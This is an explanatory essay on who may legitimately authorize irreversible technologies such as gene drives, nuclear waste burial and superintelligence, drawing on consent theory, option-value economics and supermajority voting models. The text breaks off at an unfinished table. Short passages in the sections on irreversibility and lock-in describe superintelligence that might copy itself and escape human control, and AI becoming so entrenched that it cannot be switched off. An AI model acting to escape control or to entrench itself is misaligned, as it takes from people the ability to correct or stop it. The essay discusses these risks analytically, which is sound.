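# Irreversible technology decisions and the democratic authorization they require

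## What does it mean for a technology decision to be legitimate?

Democracies can reverse most of their decisions. If a parliament raises a tax that turns out to be unfair or useless, the next parliament can repeal it, and the government can even refund the money. A parliament that permits the release of a gene drive can later withdraw its permission, but it cannot recall the organisms. A gene drive is a genetic element that more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population far beyond the place of release.

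Other technologies raise the same difficulty. Solar geoengineering, cooling the Earth by reflecting away some sunlight, could be dangerous to stop suddenly. Nobody can call back a radio message sent to a possible civilization elsewhere. Superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, might leave people unable to reverse the decision to build it. All of these would affect people who had no part in the choice. Who has the right to make such a choice is a question of legitimacy, a word with at least two everyday meanings.

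### The right to decide, and the belief in that right

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept even when they disagree with it. Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people believe that a decision-maker has that right. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes the two for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. It points out that people who argue over whether that organization is legitimate disagree about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many people believe in it. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in the second sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he considered a regime legitimate when its subjects had faith in it, whether that faith rested on tradition, the ruler's charisma or trust in the law.

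The right to make a decision and the public's belief in that right can exist separately. A developer who hides the risks of a trial from a village may win the village's full confidence and still have no right to proceed. The public may also distrust a regulator that follows a fair law. Surveys of trust therefore measure perceived legitimacy, and a high score does not establish a right to decide. Perception still matters in practice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that international institutions thrive only if democratic publics see them as legitimate.

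A decision can also be legitimate without being just or wise. Legitimate institutions give people a reason to follow a rule whatever they think of it, much as a club member has a reason to follow the club's rules because she agreed to. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that only just institutions have the right to rule, partly because people disagree too much about justice and partly because progress towards justice requires working institutions. They conclude that critics of a legitimate but flawed institution should try to reform it rather than get rid of it.

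Losing a vote is easier to accept when the decision can be reversed. People who lose a vote on a tax can accept the result and campaign for repeal, since a law binds people "until the law is repealed" (Goodin 2011, *Democratically Binding*). People who lose a vote on a gene drive can still reform the procedure for the next release, but they cannot undo this one. They therefore have more reason than the tax's opponents to ask whether the decision-maker had the right to decide at all.

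### Authorization, consent and consultation

Authorization is a decision to permit an action that would otherwise not be allowed, made by a body entitled to do so. That body may be a ministry, a regulator, a parliament or the whole electorate, so an authorized project may never have come before the public. Consent is agreement by a person or community that could have stopped the action by refusing. In a consultation, officials ask people for their opinions and then decide, so the people consulted have no power to stop the action by refusing.

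We can tell consent from consultation by what happens when people say no. If their consent is required, the project ends. If officials are only consulting them, it may go ahead anyway. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of public involvement on eight rungs by this standard. People who are merely informed or consulted have no assurance that the powerful will heed them. On the fifth rung, placation, citizens may advise, but powerholders keep the right to decide. Citizens can negotiate only from the sixth rung, partnership, upward, and on the top two they hold most of the seats or full control.

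A newer scale, from *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), defines the steps more exactly. It sorts decisions about AI by how much power an organization has handed to a democratic process, such as a panel chosen by lottery. At level 0, the organization decides alone. At level 1, the panel's conclusions inform the organization, which interprets them as it likes. At level 2, the panel writes a complete decision that takes effect by default, though the organization can amend or veto it by a procedure fixed in advance. From level 3 up, the panel's decision is binding. The two highest levels add control over when such a process starts and over the rules that govern it. The quality of a panel's discussion is poor evidence of its power, because a panel can be equally large, well informed and representative at level 1 and at level 3.

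Developers and their critics argue over terms such as "consent" and "acceptance" because the terms imply different powers for the people affected. Moloo (2018) objected that Target Malaria, a research consortium that works on gene-drive mosquitoes, spoke of "engagement" and "community acceptance" but avoided the word "consent". The consortium replied that nobody could obtain consent from every person whom a mosquito release affects. Both points can be true. Even if individual consent is impossible, that does not make acceptance equivalent to it. Some other body has to give permission, and someone has to show that this body is entitled to give it.

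Appeals to hypothetical consent also need care. Immanuel Kant held that a law is rightful if everyone *could* have consented to it, and later philosophers have built theories on what people would agree to under ideal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Simmons objects that such arguments show at most that an institution is morally defensible, and that only actual consent makes it legitimate. Even if Simmons's view is too strict, relying on hypothetical consent is dangerous in technology decisions, because any confident developer can claim, without asking people, that they would agree if they understood the technology.

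### Good procedure and good results

A decision-maker can defend its right to decide by pointing to who took part and how, or by pointing to what the decision achieves. Political scientists call these input and output legitimacy. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) describes them with Abraham Lincoln's phrases: government *by* the people, where decisions express what the people want, and government *for* the people, where decisions serve their common interest.

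Fair procedure and effective results can conflict. Judged by procedure alone, unanimous agreement is hard to improve on, since people who agreed to a decision can hardly complain that it wronged them. But Scharpf notes that where people's interests conflict, seeking consensus may block every effective solution. Majority rule gets more done, but it depends on the minority trusting the majority to consider its welfare, and Scharpf thinks that trust requires a sense of shared identity. Majority rule also assumes that the people who decide are roughly the people who live with the outcome. He observes that this assumption fails even for an interest rate, when a decision by the German central bank eliminates jobs in France. The mismatch would be much larger for a technology whose effects cross every border.

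Philosophers have objected to each defence taken alone. David Estlund points out that flipping a coin is also a fair procedure, so fairness cannot be the only thing that makes a vote legitimate. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that the appeal to results will persuade only those who stand to gain.

It is also not obvious whose judgment produces better results. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem shows when a larger group is more likely to be right. If one of two options is correct and each voter, judging independently, has a 60% chance of picking it, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each voter's chance is only 40%, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. The theorem therefore supports letting the public decide questions that ordinary people tend to get right, and a small body of specialists decide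 those that ordinary people tend to get wrong. People arguing over an unfamiliar technology usually also disagree about which kind of question it raises.

Irreversibility adds a problem of timing. A government can try a tax, look at the results and let voters judge them. The results of an irreversible release arrive too late to reverse it, so when the decision is made, anyone who defends it by its results can only offer a forecast. One can conclude that legitimacy must then depend more on the procedure, or equally that the forecast should come from people who are good at forecasting.

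### Two answers, and how they combine

Those conclusions lead to two rival answers. The first is that irreversible choices need wider authorization than ordinary policy. The Hawaiian non-profit ʻĀina Momona makes a version of this argument in its statement *Governance, Engagement, Consent*, which says that governments should obtain the free, prior and informed consent of the governed because gene drives spread by design, cross borders and have irreversible effects on ecosystems. Wider authorization can mean a larger share of the votes, such as the supermajorities that Goodin considers democratically desirable for "big decisions" like amending a constitution. It can mean asking more people, as under the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It can also mean requiring approval from several bodies. Each of these requirements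 makes it easier for a few holdouts to block a project that would have done a great deal of good.

The second answer is expert caution, the view that specialists with a duty to avoid disaster should make or block the decision, whatever the majority wants. The idea goes back to Plato, who wanted those who know best to rule. The standard objection is that knowing the right answer does not give anyone the right to impose it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz replied that this shows only that knowledge is not enough for authority, and that it may still be necessary. Fabienne Peter raises a difficulty that seems harder to escape, which is that the evidence on political questions often does not determine a single answer. For example, an ecologist can estimate how far a modified mosquito will spread, but ecology does not settle how much ecological risk to accept for fewer deaths from malaria.

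The objection has less force against experts who can only block. A specialist who vetoes a release imposes no new technology on anyone, although people who would have benefited still lose out. An expert veto is also compatible with a public vote, because a release can be subject to both. The public can vote directly or through a parliament that votes on the particular matter. Some existing arrangements include both an expert veto and a requirement for public approval, some include only the veto, some only the approval requirement, and some neither.

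| | The public must say yes | The public need not say yes |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts can block** | Finland's repository for spent nuclear fuel: a safety authority assessed it and Parliament voted on it | US permits for releasing modified insects: a federal agency decides and may have to consult the public |
| **Experts cannot block** | Swiss constitutional amendments on technology: voters and cantons decide | Anthropic's 2023 exercise on AI principles: the company consulted the public and decided alone |

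The Finnish repository, on the island of Olkiluoto, will hold spent nuclear fuel permanently in tunnels 400 to 450 metres deep in the bedrock. Parliament approved the project in principle in 2001. Finland's nuclear safety authority and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing it since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The authority backed the operating licence in August 2026. The government formally decides, but the applicant needs a favourable safety finding, which gives the authority something close to a veto. The licence, the first in the world for such a facility, followed in October, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

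In the United States, a developer needs a permit from the Department of Agriculture to release a modified insect that could harm plants. Federal law on environmental review may then involve the public. ʻĀina Momona, drawing on a 2016 report by the US National Academies, explains that agencies sometimes hold a hearing or comment period for a shorter assessment and must consult the public for a full impact statement. Neither procedure lets the public block the release. In Switzerland, by contrast, any constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, and no scientific body can overrule them. In 2015 Swiss voters approved an amendment that opened the way to genetic testing of embryos before implantation.

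Anthropic, an AI company, asked a roughly representative group of Americans in 2023 to propose and rate principles for an AI system to follow. It edited the results, trained a research model on them and later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues rate this as arguably level 1 on their scale. The exercise belongs in the bottom right of the table because neither the participants nor any outside body of experts could have stopped the company from ignoring the results.

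### Permission to proceed and power to stop

"The public must have a say" can mean that a project waits until the public approves it, or that it goes ahead unless the public objects. These rules can give opposite results from identical opinions. Suppose that in a parliament of 100 members, 40 favour a release, 30 oppose it and 30 are undecided and abstain. The release fails if it needs the approval of 51 members, but goes ahead if 51 members must object to stop it. The undecided members determine the outcome in both cases, because abstaining has the same effect as opposing the release under the first rule and supporting it under the second.

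Neighbouring Estonia and Finland are moving in opposite directions on whether parliament must approve nuclear plants. While debating its new nuclear energy law, Estonia's parliament added a requirement that it approve any decision to construct a plant, so none can be built without its vote, World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law* reports. Finland's government has proposed a new act, which it wants in force on 1 January 2027, that would let ministers take the decision in principle and send it to Parliament as a report, according to World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*. Parliament would no longer vote on such projects, as Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law* notes. Finnish members could still pass a law against a plant or bring down the government, but they would have to organize themselves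 to do it, and a project that now stalls without their vote could proceed if they did nothing.

A public vote in favor gives the developer a mandate to point to afterwards, whereas a public that doesn't object may have approved of the project or may never have heard of it. Even a yes vote need not require the project to go ahead. The Finnish Parliament's vote allowed the repository but did not oblige the safety authority to approve it.

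The choice between these rules matters less for a tax, because people who miss the chance to object can seek repeal. They can't stop a self-spreading organism once it has been released. A public that withholds permission can usually grant it later, so it keeps its option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. This is a strong reason to ask for permission before taking an irreversible step. The reason is weaker where waiting also does lasting harm, as it may for families in a malarial region awaiting a vote.

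## When is a technology decision irreversible?

A rule that irreversible decisions require special permission needs a narrow definition of "irreversible." Otherwise it would apply to every decision a government makes, because lost time can never be recovered. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) uses two examples to show why the word needs a narrower meaning. A person who spends the afternoon playing tennis can never spend that afternoon working, and a country that delays an oil project by five years goes without the oil for those five years.

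In a more practical sense, a decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost more or take longer than anyone can realistically bear. An irreversible change is cause for alarm only if it is also for the worse and large enough to matter. Sunstein sees no reason to take special precautions against losing a wisdom tooth, for example, even though the loss is permanent.

### Lost flexibility and lost things

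Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible harm may mean either of two things. One is lost flexibility. Where divorce is difficult, a couple has good reason to find out more about each other before marrying, because it will be hard to act on what they learn afterwards. The other is the loss of something unique. Money cannot replace a species of tiger that dies out, and an artificial watercourse cannot replace a wild river whose value lies partly in its history. Sunstein adds that unique things are not infinitely valuable, since even people who love a beach will pay only so much to protect it.

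The two kinds of loss can occur separately. A company that buys specialized machinery loses flexibility because it can't recover the money, but it destroys nothing unique. Officials who flood a valley knowing exactly what it is worth lose no chance to learn, but they destroy something irreplaceable. The distinction matters for policy because lost flexibility is a reason to wait for better information, whereas uniqueness is a reason for care even when there is nothing left to learn.

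Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle is based on the value of flexibility. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he pairs it with a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for special precautions against worst cases. He defends the second principle mainly on the grounds that people sometimes give too little weight to catastrophic losses, and that politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

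### The value of waiting

The economics of lost flexibility goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They imagined an authority that must either preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing how much the forest is worth. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the argument with two periods. If the authority preserves the forest in the first period, it can choose again in the second, once it knows more, whereas logging leaves it nothing to decide.

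A conventional analyst works out the average future benefit of preserving, *P*, and of developing, *D*, and takes the larger average. An analyst who expects to learn works out which use would be better in each possible future, and then averages those better results. The difference between the two figures is the option value:

E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*]) ≥ 0

Here E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The difference cannot be negative, because someone who chooses after learning can always make the choice they would have made anyway. This difference raises the value of preserving now but not the value of logging now. The result does not depend on any dislike of risk, but an authority gains from waiting only if it learns something in the meantime.

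Suppose a project has a 70% chance of gaining 60 units and a 30% chance of losing 100. Delaying the project loses 10 units but shows which outcome would occur, so a developer who waits goes ahead only if the project would produce the gain.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 | 12 |
| Wait, then decide | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 − 10 | 32 |
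| Act now, able to undo it for 5 before harm occurs | 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 5 | 40.5 |

A developer who cannot undo the project should wait, even though acting now has a positive expected value and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the developer could undo it for 5, acting now would be better than waiting. The odds and payoffs are the same in both cases, so irreversibility alone makes waiting the better choice. Waiting becomes better once undoing the project would cost more than about 33.

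The example assumes that a delay is certain to reveal the truth. If the delay might not reveal it, and the developer would then go ahead anyway, waiting is worth 32 when it succeeds and 2 when it fails. Waiting is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than one in three.

Economists have rarely measured option values for real environmental decisions, and the evidence is too thin to say how large they usually are. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the price people put on committing before they could learn more was over 75% of what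 they would pay for the improvement.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Arrow and Fisher assumed that people learn more over time whether or not they cut down the forest. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". Disagreements about whether to delay a technology are often about whether this assumption holds.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can adopt a new technology, such as generative AI, one sector at a time. The technology raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Under reasonable conditions, the best path is to adopt slowly and speed up only when a disaster has become unlikely. A technology that could raise growth more should generally be adopted more slowly, because in the model its capacity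 for damage grows along with its benefits.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover a technology's harms only by using it. A simple example shows what difference this makes. A technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 3 in each. The probability that it is harmful is *p*, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first.

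If nobody could learn anything, adopting would be worthwhile only if *p* were below 33%. If full use reveals the harm and the planner can then withdraw, adopting is worth 1 − 3*p* in the first period plus 0.9 × (1 − *p*) in the second, which is positive for *p* up to about 49%. So even a planner who expects the technology to do more harm than good may have reason to try it. If adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption is best only when *p* is below about 21%. Above that, the planner should start smaller or not at all. Learning by doing is therefore a much weaker argument for speed when people can't withdraw what they have tried than when they can.

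A limited trial may combine the advantages of acting and waiting, but only if it stays contained. In the model of company AI adoption in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), greater uncertainty makes it more valuable to postpone an irreversible deployment, but can also make a pilot with limited losses more valuable. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator choose between releasing an AI system immediately and testing it in a closed trial, or sandbox, then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. A company can withdraw an AI system from a few hundred testers, but a field trial of a gene drive might already amount to its release.

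### Degrees of irreversibility

Bringing back a forest is possible but slow, and the new forest may differ from the old one. The OECD chapter therefore refers to "many gradations of irreversibility". Bergen, who writes on the ethics of nuclear technology, calls a technology reversible only if people can stop developing and using it and can also undo its undesirable results. A technology can meet only one of these conditions. For example, governments could agree to stop sending messages to the stars, but this would not affect the messages already on their way.

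Five questions help place a decision between fully reversible and fully irreversible: what reversal would cost, how long it would take, who could do it, whether the technology spreads by itself, and whether it takes away people's ability to reconsider. The answers below are rough judgments, and those for superintelligence are the least certain.

| | Cost of reversal | Time needed | Who could reverse it | Spreads by itself? | Removes the ability to reconsider? |
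|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gene drive** | High, probably a second release to counter the first | Many generations of the species | Whoever can build a working countermeasure | Yes | No, but the old population may be gone |
| **Stratospheric particles** | Low to stop, but a sudden stop could be harmful | A year or two for particles to fall | Whoever is putting them there | Winds carry them, but they do not multiply | Only if stopping becomes too dangerous |
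| **Radio message** | No price would buy it back | Never | Nobody | It travels on, but does not multiply | For this message, yes |
| **Nuclear waste** | Rises as workers seal the tunnels | Longer as closure approaches | A state with the money and skill | Not while the barriers hold | Gradually, as retrieval becomes unrealistic |
| **Superintelligence** | Unknown, possibly beyond any price | Unknown | Possibly nobody | It might copy itself | Possibly, if people lose control of it |

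Whether people can still reconsider a decision deserves more attention than the cost of reversing it. A later, richer generation may decide to pay for an expensive reversal, but greater knowledge or wealth will not help people who can no longer reconsider.

Nuclear waste shows how a decision can become less reversible over time. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency wants operators to be able to recover waste until a repository closes, possibly a century after the first waste goes in. Its reasons are that later generations might want the waste as fuel, find ways to make it less harmful, or discover that the repository works worse than expected. Bergen cites Yannick Barthe's objection that most of these events become more likely as time passes, while retrieval becomes harder.

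### When refraining is irreversible too

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a child dies of malaria while regulators study a gene drive, that death is as permanent as the extinction of a species. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein himself argues that a strong precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to act, is useless as a guide because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

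For some years, several American appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and that judges should usually halt projects that threatened it. They made an exception where halting the project would do irreparable environmental harm. For instance, a ban on using a logging road could keep crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through the forest. The Supreme Court later rejected the general presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side.

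The same weighing complicates climate policy. Option value did not settle whether to cut emissions early, because both cutting and waiting meant losing options. The judge Richard Posner argued for early cuts because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long that cutting early gives governments the option to limit warming later at lower cost. Others used the same theory to argue that governments should wait until they know more about the damage, since money spent on cleaner power stations can't be recovered either. Sunstein favors early cuts because he judges the permanent losses from warming to be larger.

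In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that refraining is irreversible. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and could expect about 1,400 if ageing were cured. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately increases average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

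This calculation counts only people alive today, as Bostrom acknowledges. He notes earlier work in which very long delays can be justified once future generations are counted. The calculation also takes no account of how the deaths are distributed. It would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which few people would accept. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent under present circumstances.

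Bostrom's more detailed models allow for delay, and their results resemble those of Arrow and Fisher. Delay is most valuable when the initial risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. In these models, the best delay is usually a few years at most. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed a much longer delay in July 2026, with the world putting off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. People who disagree about how long to wait may share the same theory of option value but differ over how dangerous the technology is and how fast safety research can go.

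Irreversible losses on both sides therefore do not simply cancel out. In the worked example, the loss of 10 from waiting can include deaths during the delay. Waiting remains the better choice until that loss reaches 30, when acting and waiting are worth the same. The two sides usually differ because a delay forfeits the benefits of a limited period and leaves the project available afterwards, while a disastrous release forfeits everything that would have followed. The case for caution is strong when the proposed delay has a fixed length and research to fill it, but weaker when the delay has no end or the research has little chance of success.

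Waiting can also permanently remove the option it is meant to preserve. A species that a project could have saved may die out before anyone approves the project. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause on AI could become a permanent ban, so people would never get AI's benefits. In such cases both acting and waiting are irreversible, and the only way to choose between them is to compare the size and likelihood of the losses.

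Flexibility is also not always worth having. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to choose badly when he heard the Sirens. Sunstein points out that a society may likewise bind itself in advance, for instance through a constitution, if it expects later decision-makers to be short-sighted or captured by special interests.

### Gradual lock-in

Some technologies become irreversible at a single moment, such as when a gene drive is released or a message is transmitted. Others become irreversible gradually, as past choices make it steadily harder to switch to an alternative. Economists call this lock-in. Bergen traces it to many small commitments, such as equipment, regulations, training and habits of thought, each of which takes money or effort to undo. These commitments also depend on one another, so undoing one may mean undoing several.

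The United States became locked into burying nuclear waste in this way before it had opened a single civilian repository. A scientific committee recommended burial as the most promising method in 1957, and research on it drew money and attention away from alternatives. In 1977 President Carter halted commercial reprocessing, which left the country with more long-lived waste to dispose of. A 1982 law committed the government to burial, and in 1987 Congress limited the search for a site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration gave up on that site in 2011, but burial remained the preferred solution. Bergen concedes that nobody can prove officials would have rejected a better method. But one reason no better method was ready is that they had spent decades developing burial.

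Projects also become harder to abandon as they progress, so even an accurate study of their effects may change nothing if it comes late. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before going ahead. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that courts should take seriously the harm of starting without a proper study, because officials are less likely to abandon a nearly finished project than one they have just begun.

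Several writers expect AI to follow the same pattern on a larger scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that hand more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until no one can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society in this way, even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organization may keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off and still be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative.

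These are forecasts, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. An interruption might give people time to rebuild what they had given up. Lock-in is also avoidable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent backup systems, tested procedures for switching to them, and staff who still know how to do the work.

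When lock-in is gradual, a rule that requires permission before an irreversible step may have no step to apply to. A government might adopt the project in the worked example because it expects to be able to undo it for 5. If dependence has raised that cost to 50 by the time the harm comes to light, acting first was worth 27, less than the 32 from waiting, and the government took the worse option without anyone knowingly choosing it. To guard against this, a government could set a date for renewing its permission and, before each renewal, run the service without the technology to find out whether it still can.

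### Who should hold the option

Arrow and Fisher's argument involves a single decision-maker. A dictator, a company, a panel of ecologists and an electorate would reach the same answer from the same figures. If the figures favour waiting, whoever decides has a reason to wait, but the argument doesn't establish that any of them has the right to decide.

In practice the figures differ from person to person. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable, and Sunstein notes that the burden of keeping an option open may fall on those least able to bear it. Suppose that one person in the worked example loses 10 from the delay, while another, who has the disease that the project might cure, loses 40. Acting is worth 12 to both, but waiting is worth 32 to the healthy person and only 2 to the sick one. If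 we average the two losses, waiting is worth 17, which is more than acting, but someone first has to decide that the average is the right measure.

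## Does an irreversible choice need more than a simple majority?

When people disagree about whether waiting is worthwhile, a democracy usually decides by majority vote. Because the losers cannot reverse an irreversible decision by winning a later vote, some writers conclude that it should require a supermajority, a voting threshold above one half, such as two thirds.

### Today's minority and tomorrow's majority

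West German scholars debated this argument in the 1980s, while protest movements opposed policies that parliaments had lawfully adopted. *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the limits of majority democracy"; Guggenberger and Offe, 1984) collected 18 chapters on majority rule. The technologies in dispute were mainly nuclear power, genetic engineering and weapons. The philosopher Robert Spaemann discussed the state's responsibility for the side effects of nuclear fission and genetic manipulation in his chapter, *Technische Eingriffe in die Natur als Problem der politischen Ethik* (Spaemann, 1984). Claus Offe, one of the editors, wrote in an essay reprinted in *Herausforderungen der Demokratie* (Offe, 2003) that nuclear waste would shape living conditions for thousands of years like a fact of nature. He gave military and armament decisions as a similar case.

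A later German study, *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (Andrae, 2017), argues that a majority can claim to bind a minority over time only if the minority could change the rule once it became the majority. Andrae distinguishes the power to repeal a law from the power to undo its effects. When a parliament gives up nuclear power, for example, it can repeal the law but still has to deal with the waste. The political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively", and Andrae replies that this means little unless voters can undo the effects as well as the law.

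Some participants in the debate went further and denied that a majority could bind a minority at all on questions of survival, freedom or a livable environment. The legal scholar Reinhold Zippelius rejected this in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (Zippelius, Lohmar and Strübel, 1987). He argued that such questions need a binding procedure more than ordinary ones do because people are more likely to fight a civil war over them, and that if the majority does not decide, some minority that believes it knows better will.

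Zippelius is right that someone has to decide, but two of his arguments for majority rule are weak when a decision is irreversible. He hopes that open debate will correct mistakes by trial and error, which requires decisions that voters can revise. He also holds that people who reject a political system must be free to leave the country, but leaving does not protect them from a gene drive that crosses borders. His remaining argument, that every person's conscience deserves equal weight, supports giving each person one vote but does not settle how many votes a proposal should need. Democracies already vary in how many they require. Norberto Bobbio points out in *Die Mehrheitsregel* (1981) that majority rule is neither unique to democracies nor their only way of deciding.

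The argument from revisability does not justify a particular threshold either. Under a two-thirds rule, up to a third of voters can still lose permanently, and they have no better chance of reversing the decision than a losing 49% would have under simple majority rule. A particular threshold needs another justification, such as the risk, which economists have modeled, that a narrow majority reflects only the mood or circumstances of the day.

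### Voting before people know what they will gain

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, modelled a group that votes on an irreversible project. Their model works as follows:

1. There are two periods. In each, every voter has a 50% chance of benefiting from the project, whatever happened to that voter before and whatever happens to the others.
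2. The project costs everyone an amount *c* per period, between 0 and 1. Those who benefit gain 1 − *c*, and the rest lose *c*.
3. At the first vote, people know whether they would benefit now but not whether they would benefit later.
4. If the project passes, it stays for both periods. If it fails, people learn whether they would benefit in the second period and vote again under the same rule.

If a good project has *c* = 0.2 and the electorate is very large, people who do not benefit now would lose 0.2 in the first period and gain an average of 0.3 in the second, so adopting the project immediately is worth 0.1 to them. Under simple majority, the project has about an even chance of passing the second vote, because about half of the voters will benefit. Waiting is therefore worth half of 0.3, or 0.15, so they vote no. Under a two-thirds rule, the project would have almost no chance in the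 second vote, so waiting is worth about nothing and they vote yes. The higher threshold therefore makes the first vote unanimous instead of divided, and the good project passes sooner.

With a bad project, *c* = 0.8, the incentives are reversed. People who benefit now would gain 0.2 and then lose 0.3 on average, so they expect a net loss of 0.1. Under simple majority they still vote yes, because the project may pass next time even if they block it now, and waiting has a larger expected loss of 0.15. Under a two-thirds rule they can safely vote no.

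| Average result per person | Good project (*c* = 0.2) | Bad project (*c* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, one final vote | 0.6 | 0 |
| Simple majority, with a second vote | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Two thirds, with a second vote | 0.6 | 0 |

The first two rows show that a society can be better off without the option to wait. An extra option could never hurt a single decision-maker, but here it changes how everyone votes. Messner and Polborn prove that, with more than five voters, one final vote by simple majority beats even the best supermajority rule with a second vote, on average across all projects. The difference comes from middling projects, which a single vote approves when most people benefit, while a supermajority rule blocks nearly all of them. This difference shrinks to nothing as the electorate grows.

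The model is a poor reason to rush a vote on a dangerous technology, because its voters know the project's cost from the start and learn only about their own gains. Waiting would also have the option value that Arrow and Fisher described if it could reveal that a release would harm everyone.

If people do not discount the future and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold in the model lies between 7/11 (about 63.6%) and two thirds. Simple majority is the worst rule, worse even than unanimity. The exact threshold matters less in a very large electorate, because almost exactly half of the voters benefit in each period. Any threshold clearly above one half then gives an average result of about 0.19 per person, compared with 0.10 for simple majority.

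Two of the paper's extensions limit what it can show about irreversible technologies. The more reliably people can predict their own future gains, the closer the best rule comes to simple majority, and it reaches simple majority when their predictions are perfect. The case for a supermajority also holds when the project is reversible. When Messner and Polborn let voters repeal the project in the second period, the best threshold stayed above 63.6% and sometimes rose towards 75%. They explain that a supermajority rule, which in this version also applies to repeal, makes voters consider both periods together instead of only their present gain. The model therefore supports supermajorities for projects whose winners and losers are still unknown, whether or not anyone can undo them.

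### When the majority itself changes

In Messner and Polborn's model, individuals change sides, but a large electorate stays evenly split. In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) allow the split to change. Their example is Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, which needed only a simple majority, and they also mention abandoning nuclear energy and building a dam. Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum, by contrast, required 55%.

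Voters in this model choose repeatedly between staying, which they can reconsider next time, and leaving, which is final. Staying gives everyone ½ per period. Leaving gives each person either 1 or 0, and the share of people who would get 1 changes at random from period to period, as it might after a recession or a pandemic. If voters could also reverse a decision to leave, the best policy would be to follow the majority in each period.

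Leaving is final, but people who stay can still leave later, when more of them would gain, or never. Staying therefore has an option value, and leaving is worthwhile only if the present share of winners exceeds one half by enough to outweigh the loss of that option. A simple majority can approve leaving even when this condition isn't met. If 51% would gain today, the vote passes because each of them is ½ better off by leaving at once, although the average gain this period is only 0.01.

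The best threshold is easy to calculate if the share of winners is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This special case is a derivation made here from equation (1) of the paper. Let *t* be the best threshold and δ the weight on the future, meaning what a benefit in the next period is worth now. At the threshold, the immediate gain from leaving, *t* − ½, must equal the option value of staying. In the next period, having stayed is worth *t* − *p* more than having left whenever the share of winners *p* is below *t*, and nothing more otherwise. This averages *t*²/2, so

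*t* − ½ = δ*t*²/2, which gives *t* = (1 − √(1 − δ))/δ.

| Weight on the future (δ) | Best threshold | Average number of votes until leaving wins |
|---|---|---|
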